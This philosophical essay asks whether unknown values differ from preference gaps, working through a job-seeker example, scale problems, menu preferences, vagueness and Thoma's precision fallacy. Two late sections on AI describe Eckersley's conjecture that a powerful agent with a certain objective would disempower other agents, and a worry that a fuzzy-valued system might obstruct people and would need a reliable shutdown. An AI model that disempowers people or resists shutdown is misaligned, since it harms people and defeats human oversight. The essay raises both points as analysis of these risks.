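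Riedener defends this rule, which he calls Expected Value Maximisation. On a rival view, called My Favourite Theory, Raphael should follow whichever theory he thinks most likely. He would then help Martha, no matter how much pain Baldwin was in.

### Two discussions on LessWrong

Informal versions of the argument appear on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post *Pinpointing Utility* asks how good it would be if a wizard turned you into a whale. One participant in the discussion proposed treating "becoming a whale and liking it" and "becoming a whale and not liking it" as separate outcomes. This turns uncertainty about a preference into ordinary uncertainty about what will happen.

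Another participant was fairly sure that this method could handle any uncertainty about preferences, but pointed out that the candidate utility functions and their probabilities do not determine the combined function, because someone still has to decide how much weight each candidate gets relative to the others.

The other discussion was in the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, an anonymous post about AI systems that would interpret their goals as people intend. Vladimir Nesov and rwallace disagreed there about whether people have precise preferences at all. Nesov defined a person's preference as what she would want on reflection, given unlimited computing power. On this view, a preference can be exact even if nobody knows what it is. He compared it to what a computer program does, which the source code determines even if nobody can work it out.

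Another commenter asked whether someone with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, which preserves people's bodies in the hope of reviving them. Nesov replied that preference in his sense was not obviously related to beliefs, or even to what a person currently wants.

In reply to Nesov, rwallace admitted to possibly being mistaken about some preferences and to having no unique ranking of all outcomes. The possibility of a mistake is value uncertainty, which a probability distribution can represent. But a distribution over only complete rankings cannot represent the lack of a unique ranking, because it assumes that one of them is correct, which rwallace denied.

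### What "precise" can mean

The argument is hard to assess because "precise" has at least three meanings. The table applies them to two job-seekers. The first knows that her weight on pay is 0.4 or 0.6 and gives each a probability of one half. The second job-seeker's values determine only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Meaning of "precise" | Uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6 | Values that fix only a range |
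|---|---|---|
| We can state it exactly | Yes | Yes |
| It ranks every pair of options | Yes, if the functions share a scale | No |
| The evidence fits only one version of it | Not in general | Not in general |

We can state uncertain values exactly, but this proves little, because a set of utility functions is equally exact. We can specify that the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the job-seeker it describes still has no ranking of A and B.

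The argument shows that uncertainty leaves no gaps in her preferences only if the average ranks every pair of options. This requires that each candidate function ranks every pair, that each has a single exact probability, and that their units are comparable. Even then, her choices and reports may fit many combinations of functions, probabilities and units, so they may not determine which ranking is hers.

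### Small improvements when the weight is unknown

With a probability of one half on each weight, the three job offers have these utilities:

| | A (8, 2) | B (2, 8) | A-plus (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on pay 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Weight on pay 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

If she maximizes the average, she is indifferent between A and B. She prefers A-plus, which is A with a slightly higher salary, to B, because its average is half a point higher. The job-seeker with a preference gap has the same two utility functions in her set, but she remains undecided between A-plus and B.

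Her indifference is unusual because she knows that A and B are not equally good by her own values. One is better than the other by 1.2 whichever weight is correct, and she is indifferent only because the possible differences cancel out. If she could learn the weight before choosing, she would get 5.6 instead of 5.0.

The small-improvement test therefore distinguishes a gap from this kind of uncertainty only when the person has assigned probabilities and taken an average. The head of MacIver's school had not done this, so his comparisons looked like gaps.

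### The scale problem

A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so tripling all its values doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose we triple the values of the function that has a weight of 0.4 and leave the other function unchanged.

| | A | B | A-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.4, tripled | 13.2 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Weight 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Average | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

B now beats A-plus, although neither candidate's ranking has changed and each still has a probability of one half. Adding a constant to one function would not have changed the order of the offers, since it would have raised every offer's average by the same amount.

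We get the same ranking if we leave the units alone and change the probabilities to three quarters for 0.4 and one quarter for 0.6. The averages are then 4.7, 5.3 and 5.15, half of those in the table. A person who thinks 0.4 three times as likely as 0.6 makes the same choice among any offers and lotteries as a person who thinks them equally likely but believes three times as much is at stake if 0.4 is correct. We can infer only the product of each function's probability and its scale from either person's choices. Nau found the same ambiguity between a person's beliefs about the world and her tastes.

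The choice of scale also determines how her partial ranking is completed. Suppose we keep the probabilities equal and multiply the function with a weight of 0.4 by a positive number k. She then chooses as if she were certain that her weight on pay was (0.4k + 0.6) ÷ (k + 1). This is close to 0.6 when k is near 0 and close to 0.4 when k is very large. A and B tie when k is 1, and B and A-plus tie when k is 2.25. By choosing k we can therefore produce any of the five possible completions, so the argument guarantees a complete ranking but doesn't determine which one.

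The unit of a utility function is arbitrary. The philosopher Jennifer Carr points out in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that this causes no trouble within a single function, but does when we compare the levels, units or ratios of utilities from two functions. In Carr's example, one theory values only happiness and another only the cultivation of virtue, and neither includes an exchange rate between happiness and virtue. If there is no common measure, averaging the two theories' values is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

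Several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons make no sense. Riedener quotes Edward Gracely, who called them "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thinks we can't sensibly average the units of most theories of value.

### Choosing a common scale

Carr calls this the easy problem because she thinks philosophers have reasonable prospects of solving it. Jacob Ross proposes finding two outcomes that the theories do not dispute and using the difference between those outcomes as the common unit. Christian Tarsney looks for a source of value that both theories treat alike. For example, two theories might agree about the value of pleasure even if only one also values beauty.

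In the job-seeker's case, we could assume that an extra point of pay is worth the same to her whichever weight is correct. We would then multiply the function with a weight of 0.4 on pay by 1.5, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. She is then unsure only about the value of free time, which is worth either 1.5 points of pay or two thirds of a point. The average is about 1.08, so B beats A. But we could equally assume that free time is worth the same either way and that she is unsure about the value of pay. Pay is then worth about 1.08 points of free time on average, so A beats B. The two utility functions give us no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

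Andrew Sepielli proposes that if two theories agree on the ratio between the step from x to y and the step from y to z, each step is equally large on both theories. The job-seeker's two functions agree on this ratio for three jobs with pay of 2, 5 and 8 and the same free time, and for three jobs with free time of 2, 5 and 8 and the same pay. Making the steps equal across the functions requires multiplying one function by 1.5 for the first three jobs but by two thirds for the other three, so the proposal contradicts itself here unless we add a rule for choosing the jobs.

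Ted Lockhart instead gives each theory the same range between its best and worst available options. When only A and B are available, both functions have a range of 1.2 and the offers tie. Adding A-plus increases the range of the function with weight 0.6 to 1.8, so we must multiply the function with weight 0.4 by 1.5 to match it, and B now beats A. Suppose we also add an unpaid job with as much free time as B, which scores (0, 8). Nobody would choose it over B, but it increases the range of the 0.6 function to 3.0 and leaves the range of the 0.4 function unchanged, so B then beats A-plus as well.

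| How we choose the scale | Multiplier for the function with weight 0.4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The two weights add up to one | 1 | A-plus, then A and B tied |
| A point of pay is worth the same either way | 1.5 | A-plus, B, A |
| A point of free time is worth the same either way | 0.67 | A-plus, A, B |
| Equal range over A, B and A-plus | 1.5 | A-plus, B, A |
| Equal range, with the unpaid job added | 2.5 | B, A-plus, A |

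Another method gives the functions equal variance, a measure of how widely each function's utilities spread around their average. For these offers, it produces the same rankings as Lockhart's method, including the reversal when we add the unpaid job.

We can avoid such reversals by applying either method to all possible jobs instead of only those on offer. If pay and free time can each be anything from 0 to 10, with every combination counting equally, the two functions have the same range and the same variance, so A and B tie. But the result depends on which jobs we count as possible. If pay could go up to 20, the ranges would be 14 with a weight of 0.4 on pay and 16 with a weight of 0.6, and equalizing them would put B above A. Armstrong's method of combining partial preferences had the same weakness, since adding jobs to the list changed the totals.

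Other proposals rely on facts about value instead of a formula. William MacAskill compares moral value to electric charge. One object can have more charge than another even though our unit of charge is arbitrary. In the same way, he thinks, there are facts about how much is at stake on each theory. Such facts would make the average meaningful, but the proposal doesn't give the job-seeker a way to find the right scale.

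Carr prefers an approach without theories. The person assigns probabilities directly to an option's true value, whatever that is, and averages the possible values. If the job-seeker thinks A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1.2 units, she is indifferent. She doesn't have to put separate theories on one scale, but she has to be able to say how likely A is to be better by that amount. Someone who can't compare what is at stake under the two weights will have trouble answering.

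### Starting from rankings under uncertainty

The proposals so far involve finding a common scale and then using it to rank options. In *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (uncertainty about value), Riedener (2015) instead starts with facts about which options are better for a person in her state of uncertainty, and uses them to explain what comparisons between theories mean.

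His basic theorem mainly assumes that the ranking of options under uncertainty satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition, which roughly means that the ranking matches any comparison on which all the theories agree. The ranking then follows expected value. Similarly, a person's preferences among lotteries fix the size of the steps between prizes.

Suppose the uncertain job-seeker gives each weight a probability of one half and judges that she should be indifferent between B and A-plus. The averages must then be equal, so 5.6k + 4.4 = 4.8k + 6.2, which gives k = 2.25. On Riedener's account, this indifference is what it means for a unit of the function with a weight of 0.4 to count 2.25 times as much as she had written down.

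This gives the average a clear meaning, but it doesn't help show that uncertainty leaves no gaps in her preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms include completeness, so the theorem assumes that she already has a complete ranking under uncertainty. If she has no view about how B and A-plus compare while she is unsure of her values, k can't be calculated.

Riedener regards completeness as the least plausible condition of the theorem, and he proves a version without it. He also thinks that some plausible theories of value can't be compared precisely. The basic theorem takes the probabilities as given. Another extension has to separate them from the values, which means telling a theory with a low probability and inflated values from one with a high probability and deflated values. Riedener claims only that his axioms hold for an interestingly large range of theories of value, not for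 all of them.

### Bargaining between views

We can also combine candidate functions without comparing their units by treating each as a party to a negotiation. In John Nash's 1950 solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if the negotiation failed.

Suppose that failure would leave each function at 4.4, its lowest score among the three offers. A and B each leave one function at 4.4, so the product of the two gains is zero. A-plus gives gains of 0.4 and 1.8, with a product of 0.72. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of A-plus and a one-quarter chance of B gives gains of 0.6 and 1.35, with a higher product of 0.81. Tripling one function triples every product, so the solution stays the same.

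This removes the scale problem but gives up the conclusion of the original argument. Someone who maximizes the expectation of a single utility function always finds at least one prize in a lottery at least as good as the lottery itself, but here the lottery ranks above both A-plus and B. The best lottery also depends on what happens if the negotiation fails. If failure meant a coin toss between A and B, the chance of A-plus would fall from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent.

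The computer scientist Peter Eckersley is sceptical of such compromises. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, he argues that a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote against one another still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem. In Nash's solution, the exchange rate between the parties' gains depends on where they start.

### When a candidate has gaps

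The argument also assumes that every candidate on the list is a utility function. Carr's "hard problem" concerns theories that only rank options. We can't average a ranking with a number. We could assign 3, 2 and 1 to a theory's top, middle and bottom options, but this would add information about the size of the differences that isn't in the theory. We could instead reduce every theory to a ranking and combine the rankings by voting, but this would discard the information that other theories do contain about the size of the differences.

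Carr doubts that a plausible moral theory could only rank options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't represent the bombing as much worse than either donation. She thinks it more likely that some theories have imprecise values, which she represents with sets of functions. She insists that this imprecision is not uncertainty. Chile, for example, has no single latitude to be uncertain about, so the best answer to a question about its latitude is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south.

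The average may not rank every pair if some candidates are imprecise. Suppose the job-seeker thinks there is a 50% chance that her weight on pay is exactly 0.55 and a 50% chance that her values fix only a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging 0.55 with each weight in that range gives a new range, from 0.475 to 0.575. A-plus now beats B at every weight, but A and B remain unranked. If she thought imprecision less likely, the new range would be narrower. But any chance of imprecision keeps it from shrinking to a single weight, so some possible pairs of jobs remain unranked.

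When two candidates are imprecise, we also have to decide how to pair their functions. In one of Carr's examples, a person who thinks two theories are equally likely has to choose between two acts. Each theory is represented by two functions, x and y.

| Functions we average | Expected value of the first act | Expected value of the second act |
|---|---|---|
| x from both theories | 4.5 | 1 |
| y from both theories | 0 | 2 |
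| x from one theory, y from the other | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y from one theory, x from the other | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose she may choose an act only if some average ranks it highest. She may then choose either act if we pair like with like, but only the first act if we pair x with y. Neither theory determines which pairing to use, since they are rivals and each has its own set of functions. Putting both theories on a common scale would not determine the pairing either.

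Carr shows that including every pairing can discard information. Suppose two theories agree about the value of self-realization, which both treat as imprecise, but only one also values happiness. That theory should definitely assign a higher value than the other does to a life that contains both self-realization and happiness. But if we include every pairing, some pairs will combine its lowest estimate of self-realization with the other theory's highest, so the comparison will appear unsettled.

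Comparing options only by their highest and lowest values across the functions fails the small-improvement test. Carr imagines someone with two functions who can't decide between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant. One function gives the Taiwanese restaurant 3 and the Indian restaurant 1, and the other reverses these values. Both restaurants therefore have the same highest and lowest values, so this method can't distinguish them. But a dollar off at the Taiwanese restaurant makes it definitely better than it was at full price, without making it definitely better than the Indian one.

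### Choosing between menus

A person's choices among single options can't show whether she is unsure of her values. The job-seeker who gives each possible weight a probability of one half chooses between offers exactly as she would if she were certain that her weight was 0.5. Her choices may differ from those she would make if certain when she can keep several offers open and expects to learn her weight before accepting one.

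In 1979 the American economist David Kreps studied preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will choose later. Suppose she has a complete and transitive ranking of menus and meets two further conditions. She never ranks a menu below a smaller menu that it contains. And if adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them is still no improvement after other options have joined the menu. Kreps proved that, when there are finitely many options, she then ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and expected to choose the best option for whichever taste she turned out to have. In symbols, the value of a menu M is

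V(M) = Σ (highest utility of any option in M, according to taste s),

where the sum runs over all the tastes s on the list.

The table applies this idea to the job-seeker, with each utility multiplied by a probability of one half.

| Menu | Best utility at weight 0.4 | Best utility at weight 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| B only | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| A-plus only | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
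| A or B | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| A or A-plus | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| A-plus or B | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

She would rather choose between A and B next week than have A-plus now, although A-plus beats both today. She wouldn't pay to keep A available alongside A-plus, because A-plus is better at either weight. Someone certain her weight was 0.5 would value the choice between A and B at only 5.0, and would take A-plus.

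Menus can therefore reveal value uncertainty that choices among single offers don't, but they don't reveal her probabilities. Suppose we change the probabilities to three quarters for 0.4 and one quarter for 0.6, then multiply the utilities at 0.4 by two thirds and double those at 0.6. Each probability times its scaling factor is still one half, so every menu keeps its value. This is why Kreps's formula includes the probabilities in the utilities instead of stating them separately.

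The evidence from menus has other limits. It shows only uncertainty that a person expects to resolve before she chooses. If the job-seeker will never learn her weight, keeping both A and B is worth no more than having one of them. The formula is also the same whether she is unsure of her present values or expects her tastes to change. Finally, Kreps assumes a complete ranking of menus, so his theorem doesn't cover someone who leaves two menus unranked.

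### Uncertain objectives for AI systems

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single, certain objective function. He has in mind systems that allocate medical resources or control weapons, for example. His argument starts from results in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking can meet all four of these conditions, given here in simplified form:

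- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.
- If a happy group lives alongside a large enough group that is worse off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same level of welfare in between.
- Of two populations of the same size, each perfectly equal, the happier one is better.

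Each condition is plausible, but together they produce a cycle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build an AI system that rejects one of them when there is so little agreement about which to give up. He proposes making the system's objectives uncertain, and considers two ways to do it.

One option is to let the ranking have gaps. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then be gaps. If only one were missing, the others would form a chain linking the two unranked items, and transitivity would rank them. Leaving gaps preserves the conflict between the conditions, but the system still needs a rule for acting. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

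The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. The system then reports, for any two outcomes, the probability that one is better than the other. A cycle limits how confident the system can be, because every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle. The probabilities of violating each condition must therefore add up to at least 1, so with n + 1 conditions, at least one condition has a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being violated. For the four conditions above, this lower bound is one quarter.

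Eckersley prefers probabilities because they allow more flexible rules. For instance, a system might take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule uses only how likely each action is to be best, so it needs no common scale, but it also ignores how much is at stake. In the earlier example, it would have Raphael treat Martha's headache, however bad Baldwin's pain was.

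Probabilities of this kind also blur the distinction between uncertainty and a gap. For the job-seeker, the probability that A is better than B is one half, and so is the probability that A-plus is better than B, because B is still better if her weight is 0.4. The small improvement therefore leaves the probability unchanged, just as it would leave someone with a gap still without a preference. Eckersley also assigns one half, for simplicity, when two outcomes appear exactly equally good. A system that stored only this number couldn't distinguish two equally good outcomes from a case where one is much better but it's uncertain which.

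Choosing whichever of two options is more likely to be better can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose a system assigns a probability of one third to each of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. It then assigns a probability of two thirds to x being better than y, to y being better than z, and to z being better than x.

Eckersley suggests that uncertain objectives might make powerful AI systems safer. He conjectures, without proof, that a powerful agent whose objective is certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, because they might interfere. He also conjectures, again without proof, that a powerful agent with uncertain objectives will do so only if those agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

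Whether the second is plausible depends on what the agent does with its uncertainty. If it averages its candidate functions and expects to learn nothing more, it behaves exactly like an agent certain of the average, and so has the same reasons to disempower others. If it expects to learn more about its objectives, it has a reason to keep its options open, as the job-seeker does when she chooses a menu. That gives it a reason to leave people alone only if it expects to learn from them, or if disempowering them would close off options it might later want.

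## When values are unsettled rather than unknown

A person can assign a probability to a claim that is either true or false. The job-seeker can think it 50 per cent likely that a sealed envelope contains a contract for A, because either it does or it doesn't. She can also think it 50 per cent likely that the weight she gives to pay is 0.4, but only if there is a fact about what that weight is. If her values are indeterminate, there is no such fact for her to assign a probability to.

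The word "uncertain" can describe both unknown and unsettled values. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, defines value uncertainty as being unable to decide how to rank some of one's values, or how far apart they are. For example, a doctor may know what an antibiotic will do and still be unsure how to weigh her patient's recovery against the spread of resistant bacteria. The definition fits her whether she has a ranking she can't discern or has no ranking at all. The paper does distinguish value uncertainty from value instability, in which a person's values change over time.

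### The case for an unknown ranking

Suppose a traveller lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier. She slips a newspaper into the first, making it slightly heavier, but she still can't tell. Her uncertainty doesn't show that the suitcases have no order by weight.

The job-seeker may be in the same position. Suppose her weight on pay is 0.45, but she knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. B then ranks first, A-plus second and A last. She can be sure that A-plus beats A because it does at every weight in the range. The other comparisons depend on the weight, so she reports no preference. Everything she says in the small-improvement argument therefore fits a complete ranking with B at the top. Her only mistake is to infer "I don't prefer A-plus to B" from "I can't tell whether I prefer A-plus to B".

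A defender of this view has to explain why the job-seeker can't find out her own ranking, since she already knows the pay and hours of every job. One explanation comes from epistemicism, a theory of vague words. It holds that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but nobody can know what it is. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, argue that if epistemicism is true, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable after all, and no two options could be on a par. In the job-seeker's case, a job with free time of 2 would overtake B at an exact level of pay, which she could never learn. That level would be 9.33 if her weight were 0.45 and 6.91 if it were 0.55.

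This account is consistent, but it works only if something makes one weight the right one. If the job-seeker arrived at 0.45 whenever she thought carefully about the jobs, wherever she started, that would be a good reason to call 0.45 her weight. But she might arrive at 0.55 after reading about mortgages and at 0.45 after a weekend in the hills, without making a mistake either time. In that case, it is hard to say what fact she is ignorant of.

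### Vagueness in "better than"

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that the comparison has no definite answer, but that there is no gap between the options either. He compares one option with a chain of others that improve by tiny steps, such as an adventurous career with a chain of secure careers at different incomes. Piggins and Salles (2007) apply the same device to one person's preferences between two candidates for a job.

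In the job-seeker's case, the single option is B, and the chain consists of jobs with free time of 3 and pay from 0 to 10. Suppose her weight on pay can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At every weight in that range, a job in the chain beats B if its pay is at least 9.5 and loses to B if its pay is 5⅓ or less. Between those levels, which option is better depends on the weight.

We can describe this middle zone in two ways. In the first, which Broome calls hard indeterminacy, it is false that the job is better than B and false that B is better than the job. This has the structure of a preference gap. In the second, which he calls soft indeterminacy, neither claim is true or false. "Better than" is then vague throughout the zone, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair.

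Broome argues for soft indeterminacy using what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to "better than", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

Suppose the zone is a true gap with a vague upper edge, and a job near that edge pays 9.4. It is false that B is better than this job, because that is false everywhere in the gap and above it. If the edge is vague here, it is not false that the job is better than B. By the collapsing principle, the job is then better than B, so it wasn't a borderline case. The same reasoning applies to every job near the edge, so a true gap must have sharp edges. Broome finds this implausible, since nobody could detect where they were.

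Broome supports the principle with an example about naming suburbs of Canberra after great Australians. An official must name the next suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, and the two remaining candidates are Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is greater than Exe, but it isn't false that Exe is greater than Wye. Broome thinks it is plain that she should choose Exe, and that this could be plain only if Exe were greater.

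He uses supervaluation, the most widely held theory of vagueness when he was writing, to explain how a comparison can be vague. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way to make "better" precise for the job-seeker. "A is better than B" is true at some of these weights and false at others, so it is neither true nor false overall. But "A is better, B is better, or the two are equal" is true overall because it is true at every weight, even though none of its three parts is.

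| Statement | Unknown ranking | Preference gap | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus is better than A | True | True | True |
| A is better than B | True or false, but she can't tell which | False | Neither true nor false |
| A is better, or B is better, or they are equal | True | False | True |

The last two columns have the same set of weights and differ only in interpretation. Broome makes this point about Amartya Sen, who used a range of weights to compare arrangements for society. Sen counted one arrangement as better than another if it came out higher at every weight. He did not have to add that when the ranking changes with the weight, it is false that either is better.

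On the vagueness view, a small improvement also has some effect within the zone. A job with pay of 7 and free time of 3 beats B at weights above 0.5. If its pay rises to 8, it beats B at weights above about 0.45. Broome would say that the claim that the job is better has become "more true", though it is still not true.

### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) describes two men who hope to become cavaliers. They are alike in every relevant respect, except that one is clearly not bald and the other is borderline bald. Baldness makes someone a slightly worse cavalier, so the borderline man is certainly not the better one. Since it is indeterminate whether he is bald, it also seems indeterminate whether he is worse, but the collapsing principle implies that he is definitely worse.

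The example also weakens the argument from Canberra. Someone choosing a cavalier would sensibly take the man who is clearly not bald, since he can't be the worse of the two and may be the better. He is the safe choice even though he isn't definitely better. The official could choose Exe for the same reason.

Erik Carlson gave an earlier example of two alarm clocks that are identical except that only one is waterproof. It may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better, since few ever get wet. Broome replied that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value. His reply doesn't apply to the cavalier example, because baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, and it is only indeterminate whether he is bald.

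In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson makes the stronger charge that the principle leads to contradiction if there are any borderline cases. Gustafsson defends the principle against this charge. Suppose one country has ten million inhabitants, a second has the same number plus a woman who lives on its border, and a third has ten million and one. By the collapsing principle, the second country is more populous than the first and less populous than the third. This seems to make the woman both an inhabitant and not an inhabitant. But there is no contradiction if populousness comes in finer degrees than whole people. Gustafsson therefore considers the principle consistent but implausible.

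Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version of the collapsing principle to avoid counterexamples of this type. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original against most objections, but concludes that the debate seems headed for stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle.

If the principle were false, Broome's proof that vagueness leaves no room for real gaps would fail, but vagueness could still explain many apparent gaps. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that it accounts for most of their puzzling features, and his argument doesn't rely on the principle. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts Broome's proof and gives a model that allows for both vagueness and real gaps. In such a model, a job with pay of 7 might be definitely unranked against B, while it might be vague whether a job with pay of 9.4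 is unranked against B.

### Whether vagueness blocks the small-improvement test

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is indeterminate because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague. Gustafsson (2013) also thinks the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, but he rejects Espinoza's version of the objection because it relies on the mere possibility of indeterminacy.

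The range of weights shows how the objection works. The argument succeeds only if three denials are true together: A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and A-plus is not better than B. The first two are both true only at a weight of 0.5, where A and B each score 5. But A-plus scores 5.5 at that weight, so the third is false, and there is no weight at which all three are true. Each denial can still look right on its own because it is true at some weights and the claim it denies isn't definitely true.

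This objection works well against conclusions about how good the jobs are, but less well against the job-seeker's reports about herself. If a preference is a judgement, as Hausman holds, she can know that she hasn't judged A-plus better than B, just as she can know that she has no opinion about who will win an election. The test can therefore reveal a gap in her judgements, but not whether the jobs have a ranking she doesn't know, a vague ranking or no ranking at all.

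### The precision fallacy

Psychological experiments have shown that people often make inconsistent choices, which makes it difficult to measure their welfare by what they choose. Some economists respond with a method called preference purification. They ascribe to a person the consistent preferences they think she would have if she were rational, treat her departures from them as mistakes, and measure her welfare by these preferences.

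In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that there may be no single set of corrected preferences to find. She imagines someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but is far from nature. The other is large and tacky, with a long commute, but is close to nature. The flat-hunter chooses the small flat one day and the large one the next. If the flat-hunter had a fixed preference, she must have acted against her better judgement on one of those days. Thoma accepts that this sometimes happens but thinks it clearly doesn't always happen.

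She also describes three flats that can lead someone into a cycle.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose the flat-hunter compares two flats at a time and prefers whichever has more advantages. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Expected utility theory requires her to give up at least one of these preferences, but it doesn't determine which. Her desires for space, a short commute and closeness to nature may not determine which to give up either.

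Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. But it doesn't follow that there is one particular ranking the flat-hunter ought to have, which an economist could use to measure her welfare, because more than one ranking could meet that requirement.

A single vague desire can cause the same problem as unsettled trade-offs. Suppose the flat-hunter wants a tasteful flat and doesn't care how tasteful it is beyond that. She sees a long row of flats, from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from its neighbour by a detail such as one golden door handle. She is indifferent between any two neighbours, but she prefers the last flat to the first. To make her preferences transitive, she must strictly prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row, and her desire doesn't determine where.

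Attitudes to risk can be unsettled too. In a version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, people make two choices:

- €250 million for certain, or an 89 per cent chance of €250 million, a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- An 11 per cent chance of €250 million, or a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion.

Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. If money is all they care about, this violates expected utility theory. The options in the first choice differ only in 11 of 100 equally likely cases, and in those cases they offer what the options in the second choice offer. A person could restore consistency by becoming more cautious in the second choice or less cautious in the first. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change would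 better reflect that person's attitude to risk.

An economist who assumes that there is one right answer may supply it from his own values. Thoma notes that supporters of "nudging", or steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier of two snacks. Similarly, some methods of correcting risky choices assume that people should be neutral towards risk. These assumptions may have good reasons behind them, but they don't come only from the person whose welfare the economist is measuring.

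The argument would fail if everyone had an exact ranking hidden beneath their inconsistent choices. Thoma acknowledges this, but objects that some economists infer the hidden ranking from the claim that rational people must be consistent, which repeats the fallacy. When people's attitudes don't settle a comparison, she suggests either leaving their welfare unranked or openly using a standard other than those attitudes.

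The flat-hunter could settle the matter by picking a ranking and sticking to it. Thoma points out that her desires might remain as vague as before, in which case her welfare might still be indeterminate. An adviser could also estimate which ranking she will pick, and might think it 70 per cent likely that she will settle on the large flat. This probability is about her future behaviour. If nothing in her present attitudes favours the large flat, the forecast doesn't show that it is better for her.

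### Fuzzy values in AI systems

Armstrong drew a similar distinction in an online discussion of how AI systems might learn human values. He used "fuzziness" for what would remain unsettled even if a system knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. Such a system would learn from human examples where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable worlds, much as an image classifier learns to separate cats from dogs. Armstrong thought the system would be constructing its own concepts in doing this, rather than becoming less uncertain about a line people had already drawn.

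A reader asked whether the system would ever resolve the fuzziness. If not, it might spend vast resources on values that people might have had but didn't. It might also obstruct people who tried to work out their own values, since they could end up with different values from the ones it was pursuing. The reader concluded that people would need a reliable way to shut the system down, and that its safety would depend mostly on this.

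Armstrong acknowledged that there would be a loss, but thought it could be worth accepting to avoid the greater danger of maximizing a precise but wrong utility function. He thought the tradeoff was especially likely to be worthwhile if extra resources matter less to people the more they have.

The size of the loss depends on whether the job-seeker has a true weight to discover. Suppose a careers assistant with fuzzy values always chooses job D (5, 5) for her, because D scores 5 at every weight. If her true weight is 0.6, A would have scored 5.6, so she loses 0.6. If no weight is true, there is no single amount by which D falls short, and the reader's complaint about her real values has less force. But a system can have good reason to keep its values fuzzy for now without having reason to do so permanently, because she might later settle on a weight, and an assistant that kept choosing D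 would then leave her worse off.

### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Even if there is a fact about her weight, the probability model leads to a regress. In the LessWrong discussion about becoming a whale, one participant noted that a person who doesn't know her utility function might try to use that function to decide what to do about her uncertainty. But she doesn't know what the function implies she should do. She could assign probabilities to the possible answers, but she would then need to decide how to combine them, which raises the same problem again, and so on. The participant suspected that the problem might disappear if someone stated it precisely and took the limit.

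Considering further rules can sometimes settle which weight to use. Suppose the job-seeker is unsure whether to act on a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. She considers two rules for combining them, which give 0.45 and 0.55. Unsure which rule to use, she considers two further rules, which give 0.475 and 0.525. If the range keeps halving, it narrows towards 0.5, and she can stop once the remaining difference is too small to affect her choice.

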